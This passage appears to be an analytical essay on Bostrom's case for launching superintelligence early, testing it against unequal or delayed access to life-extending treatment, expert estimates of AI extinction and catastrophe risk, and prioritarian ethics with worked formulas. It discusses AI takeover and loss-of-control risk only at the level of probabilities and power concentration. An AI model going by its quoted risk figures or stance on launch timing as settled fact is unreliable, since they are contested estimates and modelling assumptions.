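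Free treatment does not guarantee equal health. England's health service is free to patients, yet the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, described in Oxford University Press' *Development and Health*, found that health varied with social position even though none of the participants were poor. If medicines developed with AI were free to everyone, well-off people might still benefit more, for instance because they see doctors sooner.

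### Evidence that gains spread

Over a longer period the record looks much better. In 1950 about 280 of every 1,000 children in developing countries died before age five, and now about 40 do. The development economist Pritchett, in *A new paper about development and aid–and monkeys*, calls progress on child deaths and schooling "amazingly fast". The gap in life expectancy between Europe and Africa has shrunk from about 25 years in 1950 to about 15 years today.

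Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics and treatment for diarrhoea account for much of the rise in life expectancy, and most of them are cheap. ThinkProgress' *Why The World Is So Unequal* reports that longer lives came first to Europe, and that poorer countries caught up quickly after 1950, when they began adopting the same methods in earnest. This history supports both sides, since the gains did spread to most of the world, but many Africans and Asians born in 1900 died decades before the gains arrived.

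Sceptics of the objection can also point out that AI has become cheaper quickly. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Someone in a poor country can often use the same free chatbot as someone in a rich one.

Use of generative AI is still uneven. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used it in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. An earlier edition of the same report (Microsoft, 2026) gives figures of 22.9% and 13.1% for the first half of 2025. The gap has grown from about 10 percentage points to 12, but use grew almost as fast proportionally in the South (18%) as in the North (20%). Microsoft bases the estimates on data from its own products,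 adjusted for its market share in each country, so small changes may not mean much.

A country can be home to the companies that build AI without using it widely. The United States ranked 21st in AI use, with 31.3% of working-age people using it, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in some of the least developed countries. Nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection.

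Access to a chatbot is a weak guide to access to medicine. Copying software costs almost nothing, but someone has to manufacture a drug, test it, ship it and give it to patients. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* recommends that funders pay for local infrastructure and trained people along with AI tools, because the tools are of little use without them. Falling AI prices make it more likely that researchers everywhere could discover treatments cheaply, but they would do much less to get those treatments to villages without a clinic.

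Amodei took a similar view in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was less confident that AI would reduce poverty and inequality than that it would invent new treatments. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He was encouraged by past campaigns, such as the eradication of smallpox, that succeeded in places with weak health services. His suggested goal was for poor countries to be much healthier by then than rich countries are today, even if rich countries were still ahead. He wrote that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI improved life in rich countries and did little for poor ones.

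Even this optimistic guess, from someone enthusiastic about the technology, has half of the benefits taking more than five to ten years to arrive, whereas in Bostrom's formulas everybody gets the full benefit at once.

### Who would bear the risk

Money would not protect anyone from extinction. But if a disaster killed only part of the population, people with money, secure food supplies and good hospitals would probably survive more often than others. Many possible harms from AI are much less severe than death.

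Lost jobs are the most discussed harm. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. They expected AI to help workers rather than replace them in about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies. So the first losses may fall mostly on office workers in rich countries, while other groups are less likely to receive new medicines. But rich countries can better afford unemployment pay and retraining, and the owners of AI companies would gain from the change that costs others their wages.

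The damage from cyberattacks depends on how well people have protected themselves. The 2017 WannaCry attack used a stolen American hacking tool and spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Most of the victims had not installed a security update that was already available. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. AI that finds and exploits flaws more quickly would most disadvantage organisations with small security teams, including many hospitals and local governments.

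Concentrated power is the most unequal harm, because by definition some people have the power and others are subject to it. It could also worsen the other inequalities. A small group that controlled a superintelligence and no longer needed other people's labour could decide who received its medicines, and nobody else would have much to bargain with.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts judged the general public and AI users to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, in which the people who take a risk do not bear most of the resulting harm.

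The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as one causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. Even with practical safety measures, they put it above 10% for five of the 24 risks, including inequality and unemployment, concentrated power, and weapons and cyberattacks. These percentages do not measure the risk of extinction, since a single software failure could cause more than $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

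The premise that everyone bears the risk therefore holds for extinction but is doubtful for almost every other risk. This doesn't weaken the objection. If the people who would wait longest for the medicine are also the least protected against smaller disasters, the launch is worse for them than Bostrom's calculation suggests, because extinction is the only failure it includes.

### How large do experts think the risk is?

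In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the version asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

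Critics dispute how much such surveys reveal. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a different survey of more than 4,000 researchers that most are not concerned about that threat. Estimates also vary with who is asked. At a public Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate before the talks was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure.

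Estimates from forecasting tournaments are lower. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with a strong record of predicting world events gave about 0.4%.

Researchers inside the leading companies have recently given much higher figures. After Jacob Coxon of Anthropic warned publicly in September 2026 about the danger of AI, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), collects his estimate and others, including a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes that governments neither regulate AI nor arrange a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*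 (Chivers 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who did not give a number, as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The table also includes estimates from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which gives LeCun's figure.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Catastrophe from AI |
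| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Catastrophe from AI |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
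| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Below 0.01% | Catastrophe from AI |

The highest risk estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since some people mean that everyone dies and others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. The estimates also cover different periods. But much of the disagreement is real, and nobody has a good way to settle it. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number, himself included, is "just making a wild guess".

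The catastrophe risk in Bostrom's formulas is the risk if a superintelligence is launched, and none of these figures quite matches it. Most of them cover the whole future of AI, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. For example, a 5% chance of extinction overall and a 50% chance that anyone launches a superintelligence imply a 10% risk from a launch.

Almost all the risk estimates are below 97%, the level at which Bostrom's simplest calculation stops favouring a launch. They matter much more for when to launch than for whether to. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his model gives a wait of at most eight months on Hinton's estimate and more than nine years on Irving's, even if the two agree on every moral question.

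Researchers' views on the pace of AI development have become clearer than their views on the odds. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

### Three access scenarios

Two numbers can describe how the benefits of a successful launch would spread. The access chance, a, is the probability that a person ever receives the life-extending treatment. The access lag, L, is the number of years from the launch until they receive it. The values below are round figures for comparing the scenarios, not forecasts.

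| Scenario | Rich people | Everyone else | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone within years | Treatment within 5 years | Treatment within 5 years | Generic lenacapavir in the 120 licensed countries |
| Rich people first, others decades later | Treatment at once | Treatment after 20 years | HIV treatment after 1996 |
| Lasting exclusion | Treatment at once | No treatment | Dialysis in the poorest countries |

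The first scenario is close to what Amodei hopes for, though he expects only half of the benefits to arrive that quickly. It would probably require a treatment that is cheap to make and easy to give, and owners who let others copy it. A single company's refusal could keep whole countries from getting the treatment for years, as Brazil's experience shows.

Important medicines of the past have usually followed the second pattern. It excludes far more people than it seems to, because anyone who dies during the 20-year wait gets nothing. Most 80-year-olds would die before the treatment reached them, while most 20-year-olds would live to receive it. In the two-group case, people due to die at 60 would be 50 when their treatment arrived.

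The third possibility, lasting exclusion, has the weakest precedent. Drugs usually become cheap once their patents expire, normally after about 20 years, and even dialysis reaches more people every decade. Lasting exclusion would probably need either a treatment that stays difficult to deliver or a group with the power and a reason to withhold it. Superintelligence might make delivery easier by helping to build clinics and train staff, but it might also make such a group more likely by giving its owners power that no drug company has had.

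## What happens to that case if access is unequal or late?

In the LessWrong discussion where a reader imagined 1,400-year lives for billionaires alone, Bostrom wrote that longevity treatments developed without superintelligence would struggle to make a difference globally if they were expensive. His formulas don't include that obstacle for treatments that a superintelligence develops.

Bostrom assumes that every survivor gets the treatment at once. The figures below are not his, because they replace that assumption with two terms, the access chance a and the access lag L. They keep his other assumptions, including that people have 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with the treatment, and that a failed launch kills everyone immediately.

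### A chance of treatment

Suppose a launch succeeds, and a person then has probability a of getting 1,400 years and otherwise keeps the 40 they had. Their life expectancy after a successful launch, V, is

V = 40 + 1,360 × a

Launching now raises their life expectancy, compared with never launching, if the catastrophe risk x is below 1 − 40/V.

| Access chance | Expected years after a successful launch | Highest risk at which a launch raises life expectancy |
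|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% |
| 50% | 720 | 94% |
| 10% | 176 | 77% |
| 1% | 53.6 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41.4 | 3% |
| None | 40 | 0% |

Halving the chance of access barely lowers the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting, and even someone with a one-in-ten chance gains from a launch that is more likely than not to kill them. The acceptable risk falls sharply only when the chance of treatment drops to around 1%. The possible gain, 1,360 years, is 34 times the possible loss, so a small chance of it can make up for a large risk. The smallest access chance that makes a launch worthwhile is x / (34 × (1 − x)), where x is the risk of catastrophe. That is one in 34 at a 50% risk and about one in 300 at a 10% risk.

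In the reader's world of 3,000 immortal billionaires, a randomly chosen person has less than a one in two million chance of getting access. A launch would then raise average life expectancy only if the extinction risk were below about one in 78,000.

### Averages and the people behind them

A 10% chance of access can mean that everybody has the same one-in-ten chance, perhaps because nobody can predict which countries will get the treatment. It can also mean that a tenth of the population is certain to get it and the rest are certain not to. Average life expectancy and the 77% limit are the same in both cases, but in the second the limit applies to nobody. The tenth with access would gain from a launch at any risk up to 97%, while everyone else would lose from a launch however small the risk.

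In the exclusive version of the two-group case, only the group due to die at 80 gets the treatment. A successful launch gives people 715 years on average, so average life expectancy rises if the risk is below 94%. The treated group's life expectancy rises if the risk is below 96%. Any risk lowers the life expectancy of the group due to die at 60, because success leaves them with the 30 years they already had and failure takes those years away.

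In cases between the shared and exclusive versions, the second group has some chance of treatment. Its members have only 30 years left to lose instead of 50, which offsets part of their disadvantage in access. They would accept as much risk as the first group if they had at least a 59% chance of getting the treatment. Below that, they have less reason than the first group to want the launch. Bostrom's claim that badly off people should generally want AI sooner therefore depends on their having reasonably good access, though not equal access.

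In his example, the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk is 18.6%. A person who will never get the treatment has a 79% chance of living to see that launch, and so about a one-in-seven chance of dying in it. They lose almost six of their 40 expected years, while those with certain access can expect about 910 years.

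The calculation may leave out some benefits of a launch, because people who never receive the treatment for ageing might still gain in other ways. If cheaper drugs gave them ten extra years, they would benefit from a launch at any risk below 20%. If they got no extra years but their lives became twice as good, the limit would be 50%. The calculation may also leave out some harms. People without the treatment could lose from even a perfectly safe launch if the owners of the AI no longer needed other people's work and those without the treatment became poorer.

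### Treatment that comes late

Now suppose everybody gets the treatment, but only L years after the launch. A person has to survive until then. With the constant one-in-40 yearly death rate of the simple model, the chance of doing so is e^(−L/40), which is 61% for a 20-year lag. Life expectancy after a successful launch is

V = 40 × (1 − e^(−L/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−L/40)

With a 20-year lag, this comes to about 865 years, and a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 95%. The limit is still 93% with a 40-year lag, but falls to 74% with a 100-year lag.

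About half of the people with HIV were on treatment after some 20 years, which suggests that a treatment for ageing would also spread gradually instead of reaching everyone at once. If it spread at a steady rate that would reach half of any group in 20 years, about 58% of people would get it before they died. The limit is again about 95%.

A delay in access therefore works like a lower chance of access. A 20-year delay is equivalent to a 61% chance of getting the treatment immediately. A delay would have to last 92 years to do as much damage as cutting everyone's chance to 10%.

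The constant death rate exaggerates the harm for the population as a whole. At that rate, 39% of people would die during a 20-year wait, compared with about 14% at today's actual rate, or somewhat more as the people now alive grow older. But the model also leaves out how unevenly those deaths would fall. A seriously ill person with a life expectancy of two years has about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving a 20-year lag if their yearly risk of death stays the same. With that lag, they would gain from an immediate launch only if the catastrophe risk were below 3%, compared with 99.9% if the treatment were available on launch day.

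A lag in access changes which deaths the argument for speed is about. If treatment takes 20 years to arrive, an immediate launch would save almost none of the 170,000 people who die today. The people harmed by a one-year delay would instead be those who die about 20 years from now, during the extra year of waiting for treatment. Their deaths count just as much, but they are not the ones advocates of speed usually describe.

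In the two-group case, where people have fixed dates of death, a longer lag can change the outcome abruptly. With a 20-year lag, everyone is 50 when the treatment arrives and both groups get it. With a 35-year lag, one group is 65 and about to live for many centuries, and the other has been dead for five years. The same rule, "everyone gets it eventually", produces the shared version with the shorter lag and the exclusive version with the longer one.

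### The best launch date

The choice of date follows the same pattern. Bostrom's timing formula needs one change, with 1/V replacing the death rate after a success. The best moment to launch is then when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − 1/V) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies this to a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, so m₀ is 1/40 and r about 0.105, as before.

| Access | Best wait | Risk at launch |
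|---|---|---|
| Certain, at once | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Certain, after 20 years | 9.5 years | 18.3% |
| 50% chance | 9.6 years | 18.1% |
| 10% chance | 11.5 years | 14.8% |
| 1% chance | 22.1 years | 4.9% |
| 0.1% chance | 41.5 years | 0.6% |
| None | Never launch | – |

A 20-year lag removes more than a third of the expected benefit but postpones the best launch date by only about two months, because it removes the same share whenever the launch happens. Delaying the launch from year nine to year ten delays treatment from year 29 to year 30. With or without the lag, one in 40 of the people who would have received treatment die during the extra year of waiting. The lag reduces the benefit of treatment and the value of a safer launch by the same proportion, so the two effects nearly cancel. The date would not move at all if the 40 years of life that people already have were worth nothing.

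The complaint that poor people will get the treatment decades late is, by itself, a weak reason for going slower. If the lag is fixed, an earlier launch means they get the treatment earlier too. A person in Malawi who expects to wait 20 years longer than a person in Germany should want almost the same launch date as the person in Germany.

People with little or no chance of treatment have interests that conflict with those of people who have access. Someone with a 1% chance of treatment would want to wait 22 years, and someone with no chance would want the launch never to happen, or to happen only when the risk was practically zero. If the launch came after 22 years instead of 9.4, a person without access would lose about one expected year instead of six, while a person with certain access would see their life expectancy drop from about 910 years to 783. Adding up the years favours the earlier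 date unless nearly everyone is excluded. Whether the conflict should be settled by adding up years is a moral question that cannot be resolved with the formula.

### If 1,400 years are not worth 35 times as much as 40

All these limits depend on counting all 1,400 years in full. The table repeats the comparison between launching now and never launching under two less generous assumptions. In one, people discount future years by 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's paper. In the other, they count every year equally but the treatment adds only 20 years.

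| Access | Every year counts in full | 3% discounting | Only 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, at once | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| Certain, after 20 years | 95% | 21% | 23% |
| 10% chance | 77% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% chance | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A person's chance of getting treatment matters far more when the medical gain is modest. In that case, someone with a one-in-ten chance of treatment should refuse a launch that carries a 5% risk of extinction, the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023 for AI in general. Under the original assumptions, the same person would accept a 75% risk. A small chance of treatment can justify a large risk only if the gain is enormous, so the speed argument can hold if access is poor or the gain is modest, but not if both are true.

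Discounting also undermines the reassuring result about lags. After a 20-year lag, each year of life counts for about half as much and many people have died, so the lag removes two thirds of the discounted gain. The best launch date in the example moves from 11.3 years away to 18.5, and the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 7.1%. With all of Bostrom's preferences included, among them his caution about risk, the best launch date moves from 8.4 years away to about 12, assuming that life becomes twice as good only when the treatment arrives.

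People who care less about the distant future therefore have a reason to delay if the treatment will come late. For them, a launch followed by a 20-year lag does little except risk their present lives, so a safer launch is worth waiting for. The effect is smaller with no discounting and only 20 extra years to gain, where a 20-year lag lengthens the best wait from 19.5 years to about 23.

It isn't obvious whether future years of life should be discounted. Few people would claim that a year of life in the year 3000 matters to them as much as next year, which favours discounting. But someone offered the treatment at 50 will presumably be as glad of it then as they would be today, and a planner who discounts that person's later life puts their present impatience ahead of their future interests. Only those who reject discounting can safely claim that a fixed lag barely affects the best date.

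### What would make access a reason to go slower

The access objection to speed is much stronger if haste itself makes access worse. Suppose racing brings the launch forward by a year but lengthens the lag between launch and access by a year, perhaps because the winner has made no plans for manufacturing or sharing the treatment. People then get the treatment on the same date as they would have without the race, so the race has only made the launch riskier.

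A smaller effect would also change the best time to launch. Suppose the lag would be 20 years if launch happened today, and each year of waiting shortened it by six months. In the example, counting every year in full, the best wait would lengthen from 9.5 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.3% to about 10%. If each year of waiting shortened the lag by a full year, there would be no medical reason to hurry until the lag had disappeared.

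The effect of haste on exclusion could be larger still. A hurried launch might give half the population the treatment, while a slower one gives it to everybody. If both carried a 50% risk today, falling by 10% a year, the hurried launch would do best after 9.6 years and would give people 472 expected years on average. The slower launch could match that even if it happened 46 years from now, about 36 years after the hurried one. Few proposals for an agreed pace involve a delay anywhere near that long, so a plan that really doubled access would be worth a much longer wait than most people have in mind.

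Someone who objects to racing on grounds of access therefore needs evidence that racing lengthens the lag or shuts people out, not just that the benefits will be unequal. Someone who objects to building the AI at all needs evidence that large numbers of people would have almost no chance of treatment, however carefully it was built. The precedents for that are weak, since most medicines eventually spread. But people who knew they were in that position would have no reason, as far as their own life expectancy is concerned, to accept even a 1% risk.

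## Does priority for the worst off favour speed or caution?

Adding up life-years counts each year equally, whoever gets it. By that measure, launching in the exclusive version of the two-group case is worthwhile at any risk below 94%, even though the group due to die at 60 can only lose. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off is an obvious remedy, but Bostrom uses the same idea to argue for launching sooner.

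### The priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard statement of the idea in *Equality and Priority* (1997). He starts with a case from another philosopher, Thomas Nagel, in which a family has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. They can move to a city, where the ill child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit assigns figures to how well each child would fare.

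| | Healthy child | Ill child |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 |

The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the ill child, and calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit suggests that the reason to help the ill child may have nothing to do with equality. He appeals instead to prioritarianism, which he calls the Priority View. He compares being badly off to being at high altitude, where breathing would be just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, helping the ill child would matter just as much if the child had no healthy sibling.

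Whether someone objects to inequality itself or gives priority to the worse off affects what they can object to about AI. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that a disaster that ruined the better off and helped nobody would be in one way good. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and he thinks it has great force but isn't decisive. Prioritarians avoid it. They have no complaint about a few people living for 1,400 years while others die at 60, unless extending those few lives makes someone else worse off.

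The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the formal version. Let w be a person's lifetime well-being. Prioritarians rank outcomes by the sum

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where the function g always rises but gets steadily flatter. Because it always rises, every gain counts for something, including a gain to the richest person alive. Because it flattens, the same gain counts for less the better off its recipient is. The priority has limits, so a large enough gain to well-off people can outweigh a loss to badly off ones.

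Whether priority for the worst off favours speed or caution depends heavily on how quickly g flattens, which the definition doesn't fix. Three simple choices for g are the square root, the logarithm and −1/w. If w is length of life in years, an extra year for someone who would otherwise die at 30 counts more than one for someone who would otherwise die at 60. It counts about 1.4 times as much with the square root, twice as much with the logarithm, and four times as much with −1/w.

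Nagel's family example shows how strong a priority people may have in mind. On Parfit's numbers, the square root and the logarithm still favour the suburb, while minus one over w narrowly favours the city (−0.150 against −0.151). Parfit warned that such figures suggest a precision that doesn't exist. Even so, anyone who would choose the city on these numbers probably gives the worse off at least as much priority as minus one over w does.

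### Bostrom's argument for speed

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off makes the best launch date for the world as a whole earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and the sick may die before the odds improve.

Bostrom anticipates the reply that poor countries have younger populations, so poor people might on average have more years ahead of them than rich people and more reason to wait. He answers that the difference in age greatly narrows the gap in remaining years, but poor people can still expect to die sooner on average.

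His timing formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose half of humanity has 50 years left on average and the other half 30, as in the two-group case, but each person's yearly chance of dying is constant and no one's date of death is fixed. The risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, and a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years. The best launch date is 11.2 years away for the longer-lived half and 7.2 for the shorter-lived half. For everyone together, it is 9.0 years away if all years count equally and 8.3 if each year for the shorter-lived half counts double.

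So priority favours speed here by about eight months. Even someone who cared only about the shorter-lived half would wait more than seven years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 24%.

### What makes someone worse off?

The argument also depends on how length of life affects who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers several measures.

One way to measure how badly off people are is by the number of years they have left. On this measure old people are badly off because they will die soon, so priority for the worse off favours speed even more strongly. Another way is to count the years they have already had, which makes the young worse off and favours a longer wait.

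Bostrom rejects years already had as the measure of who is worst off. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. If years already had were what mattered, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds this implausible. He thinks their claims are equal or, if anything, that the 20-year-old's is stronger. He prefers to count a person's total years from birth to death, by which measure the two patients are equally badly off.

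The example is a good test because both patients stand to gain the same 20 years and differ only in how much of their lives has passed. It works only if there is never a second dose, since the 10-year-old could otherwise wait for one. But anyone who counts total years also has to explain why so many people would put the young first in other cases. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) discusses one from the health care literature, in which a drug can give ten more years to a 20-year-old or to a 70-year-old, and whoever goes without it dies now. The table shows whose claim is stronger on each measure.

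| Measure of advantage | Ages 10 and 20, both due to die at 30 | Ages 20 and 70, both about to die |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The 20-year-old | Equal |
| Years already had | The 10-year-old | The 20-year-old |
| Total years | Equal | The 20-year-old |

Counting total years fits the common reaction to both cases, so Bostrom seems right to prefer it. It is less clear that this measure favours speed. He argues that young people in rich countries can expect to live longer than today's old people because they will benefit from decades of medical progress. If so, the old are worse off, and giving them priority favours an earlier launch. He leaves the question open for poor countries, where many children die young.

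Adler and colleagues reach the opposite result about age. In their model, the chance of dying at each age doesn't depend on when a person was born. An older person has already survived the dangers of youth, so they can expect a longer total life than a younger person, who is therefore worse off. They disagree with Bostrom about how much medicine will lengthen young people's lives. Bostrom's prioritarian argument about age is stronger if medicine will advance quickly without superintelligence, but in that case fewer lives would be lost by waiting for superintelligence.

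This dispute doesn't affect the two-group case, where the group due to die at 60 is worse off whether one counts years left or total years.

### If the worst off get nothing

When Bostrom says that the badly off have more to gain, he assumes that they will get the treatment. Suppose that in the timing example the half with 30 years left never gets it. The launch date that maximises total years is then 11.4 years away, because it depends almost entirely on the group with access. Doubling the weight of the shorter-lived half postpones the launch to 11.6 years, so giving them priority favours caution in this case, though it favours speed when they have access.

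Poverty complicates the argument further. Adler and colleagues find that a poor person's claim to have their life saved is stronger because they are worse off, but weaker because they would live the extra years in poverty. In their simulation of the American population, with moderate priority for the worse off, the two effects roughly cancel out and income makes no difference. Bostrom can reply that a successful launch would make everybody's extra years good, but that would require poor people to share in the new wealth as well as the medicine.

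The two-group case shows what priority implies for the choice between launching now and never launching. Here w is age at death, which is 30 for everyone if the launch fails. In the exclusive version with a square root and a 50% risk of failure, a successful launch means one group dies at 1,430 and the other at 60, and the square roots add up to 45.6. If the launch fails, they add up to 11.0, so the average is 28.3. Without a launch, the groups die at 80 and 60 and the sum is 16.7, so launching is better. The table gives the highest risk at which this remains true.

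| Priority for the worse off | Shared version | Exclusive version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% |
| Square root | 91% | 83% |
| Logarithm | 78% | 63% |
| Minus one over lifetime years | 43% | 24% |

Giving priority to the worst off lowers the acceptable risk in every row, but never close to zero. Even in the bottom row, a prioritarian would prefer an exclusive launch to no launch if the risk were 10–20%, as Hinton estimates, or 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers. At Irving's estimate of 50%, the same prioritarian would reject the launch in both versions, while someone who used the logarithm would accept it.

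The bottom row is much more cautious because its measure gives little extra value to very long lives. It values a life at minus one divided by its length in years, so all the years after 80, however many there are, add no more value than raising one person's age at death from 40 to 80.

The table also shows that much of the caution remains when everyone gets the treatment, since the limit still falls from 97% to 43% in the shared version. Bostrom's argument is about people who are badly off today, but a failed launch would make everyone badly off by killing them all at 30, and priority gives extra weight to that loss too. Exclusion lowers the limit by a further 8 percentage points with a square root, 15 with a logarithm and 19 with minus one over lifetime years.

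The figures for the exclusive version also apply if access lags by 35 years, because the group due to die at 60 would die before getting access. In the real world, some people will die young, and no one can identify them in advance. Sá Valente (2023), in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, notes that benefits early in life reach these people as well as the long-lived, whereas later benefits reach only the long-lived.

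### Before the gamble or after it

These figures come from ex post prioritarianism, which applies g to each possible length of life and then averages the results. Ex ante prioritarianism first calculates each person's life expectancy and then applies g to that. In the shared version at a 50% risk, a launch would raise everybody's expected age at death to 730. An ex post prioritarian who used minus one over lifetime years as g would still refuse to launch, while an ex ante prioritarian would accept any risk up to 97% with any of the functions.

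Every prioritarian rule has at least one of two awkward results, which an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. A coin toss will put one of two people at a well-being of 80 and the other at 20, so each has an expected well-being of 50. The alternative is a certain 49 for both. An ex ante prioritarian prefers the coin toss because it gives both people better prospects. But if well-being is valued by its square root, the result is worth 13.4 however the coin lands, compared with 14 for two people at 49. The ex ante prioritarian has therefore chosen something that is sure to turn out worse by their own standard. An ex post prioritarian avoids this by choosing 49 for both, which gives each person worse prospects than the toss.

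Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to the priority view using cases that involve only one person. They argue that someone who may develop either a mild or a severe illness, and must choose a treatment in advance, can reasonably pick the one with the larger expected benefit, and that a stranger choosing for them should do the same. Extra weight for the worse off makes sense when one person's gain is another's loss, but here there is only one person. *In Defence of the Priority View* replies that this may show that prioritarianism neglects the unity of a single life, but doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about justice between people.

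Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts that ex post priority for the worse off can favour an act that gives everyone slightly worse prospects. In one of his cases, two strangers, Tom and Ted, are equally likely to be both at 10 or both at 80. We can choose an act that would raise them to 20 if they are badly off, or one that would raise them to 91 if they are well off. The second act gives each of them slightly better prospects, but Parfit would choose the first because help matters most when they are badly off.

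In a shared launch, as in this case, everyone does well or badly together. But Parfit's answer is harder to accept here, because it implies refusing a gamble that would greatly raise every person's life expectancy, out of concern for those same people. A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that most people would refuse the gamble for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people's own interests under risk follow the same flattening function, g, the conflict between their prospects and ex post priority disappears. The reason for refusing is then each person's caution about their own life, which Bostrom already includes in his fuller models, and it has nothing to do with who gains at whose expense.

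The economist Marc Fleurbaey developed a third rule, which treats the two versions of the launch differently. For each outcome, it finds the lifespan that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those lifespans across outcomes. With a logarithm, a world where one group dies at 1,430 and the other at 60 is as good as one where everybody dies at 293. Fleurbaey's rule gives the same 97% limit as the ex ante rule in the shared version with all three functions, but the rules differ in the exclusive version.

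| Priority for the worse off | Ex ante | Fleurbaey's rule | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 93% | 92% | 83% |
| Logarithm | 92% | 85% | 63% |
| Minus one over lifetime years | 75% | 55% | 24% |

Fleurbaey's rule probably suits the objection from distributive justice best, because under it priority lowers the limit only when access is unequal. None of the rules gives the excluded group a veto. The online essay *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* explains the appeal of the ex ante approach by saying that people may run great risks for their own benefit, but nobody may impose great suffering on one person to give another great bliss. The essay adds that this depends on the exact function, and the table shows that with a logarithm, the ex ante rule would let one group impose a 92% risk of death on another that gains nothing.

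### Absolute priority

The limit on acceptable risk reaches zero only if the worst off have absolute priority. The simplest form of this, maximin, counts only the worst-off person's prospects. In the shared version, that person's life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below 98%, so absolute priority allows slightly more risk than no priority at all. In the exclusive version, no risk is acceptable, because the group due to die at 60 can only lose. If the worst off do equally well either way, leximin compares the next worst off, and so on. It would therefore favour an exclusive launch that was perfectly safe.

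A function can also come close to absolute priority without reaching it. For example, minus one over the tenth power of lifetime years lowers the ex ante limit in the exclusive version to about 1%. An extra year for a person due to die at 60 then counts about 24 times as much as one for a person due to die at 80, and an extra year at 30 counts about 2,000 times as much as one at 60. Ex post, minus one over the cube is enough to lower the limit in the exclusive version to 3%. But it also lowers the limit in the shared version to 9%, so it protects everyone from the gamble and does little for the excluded in particular.

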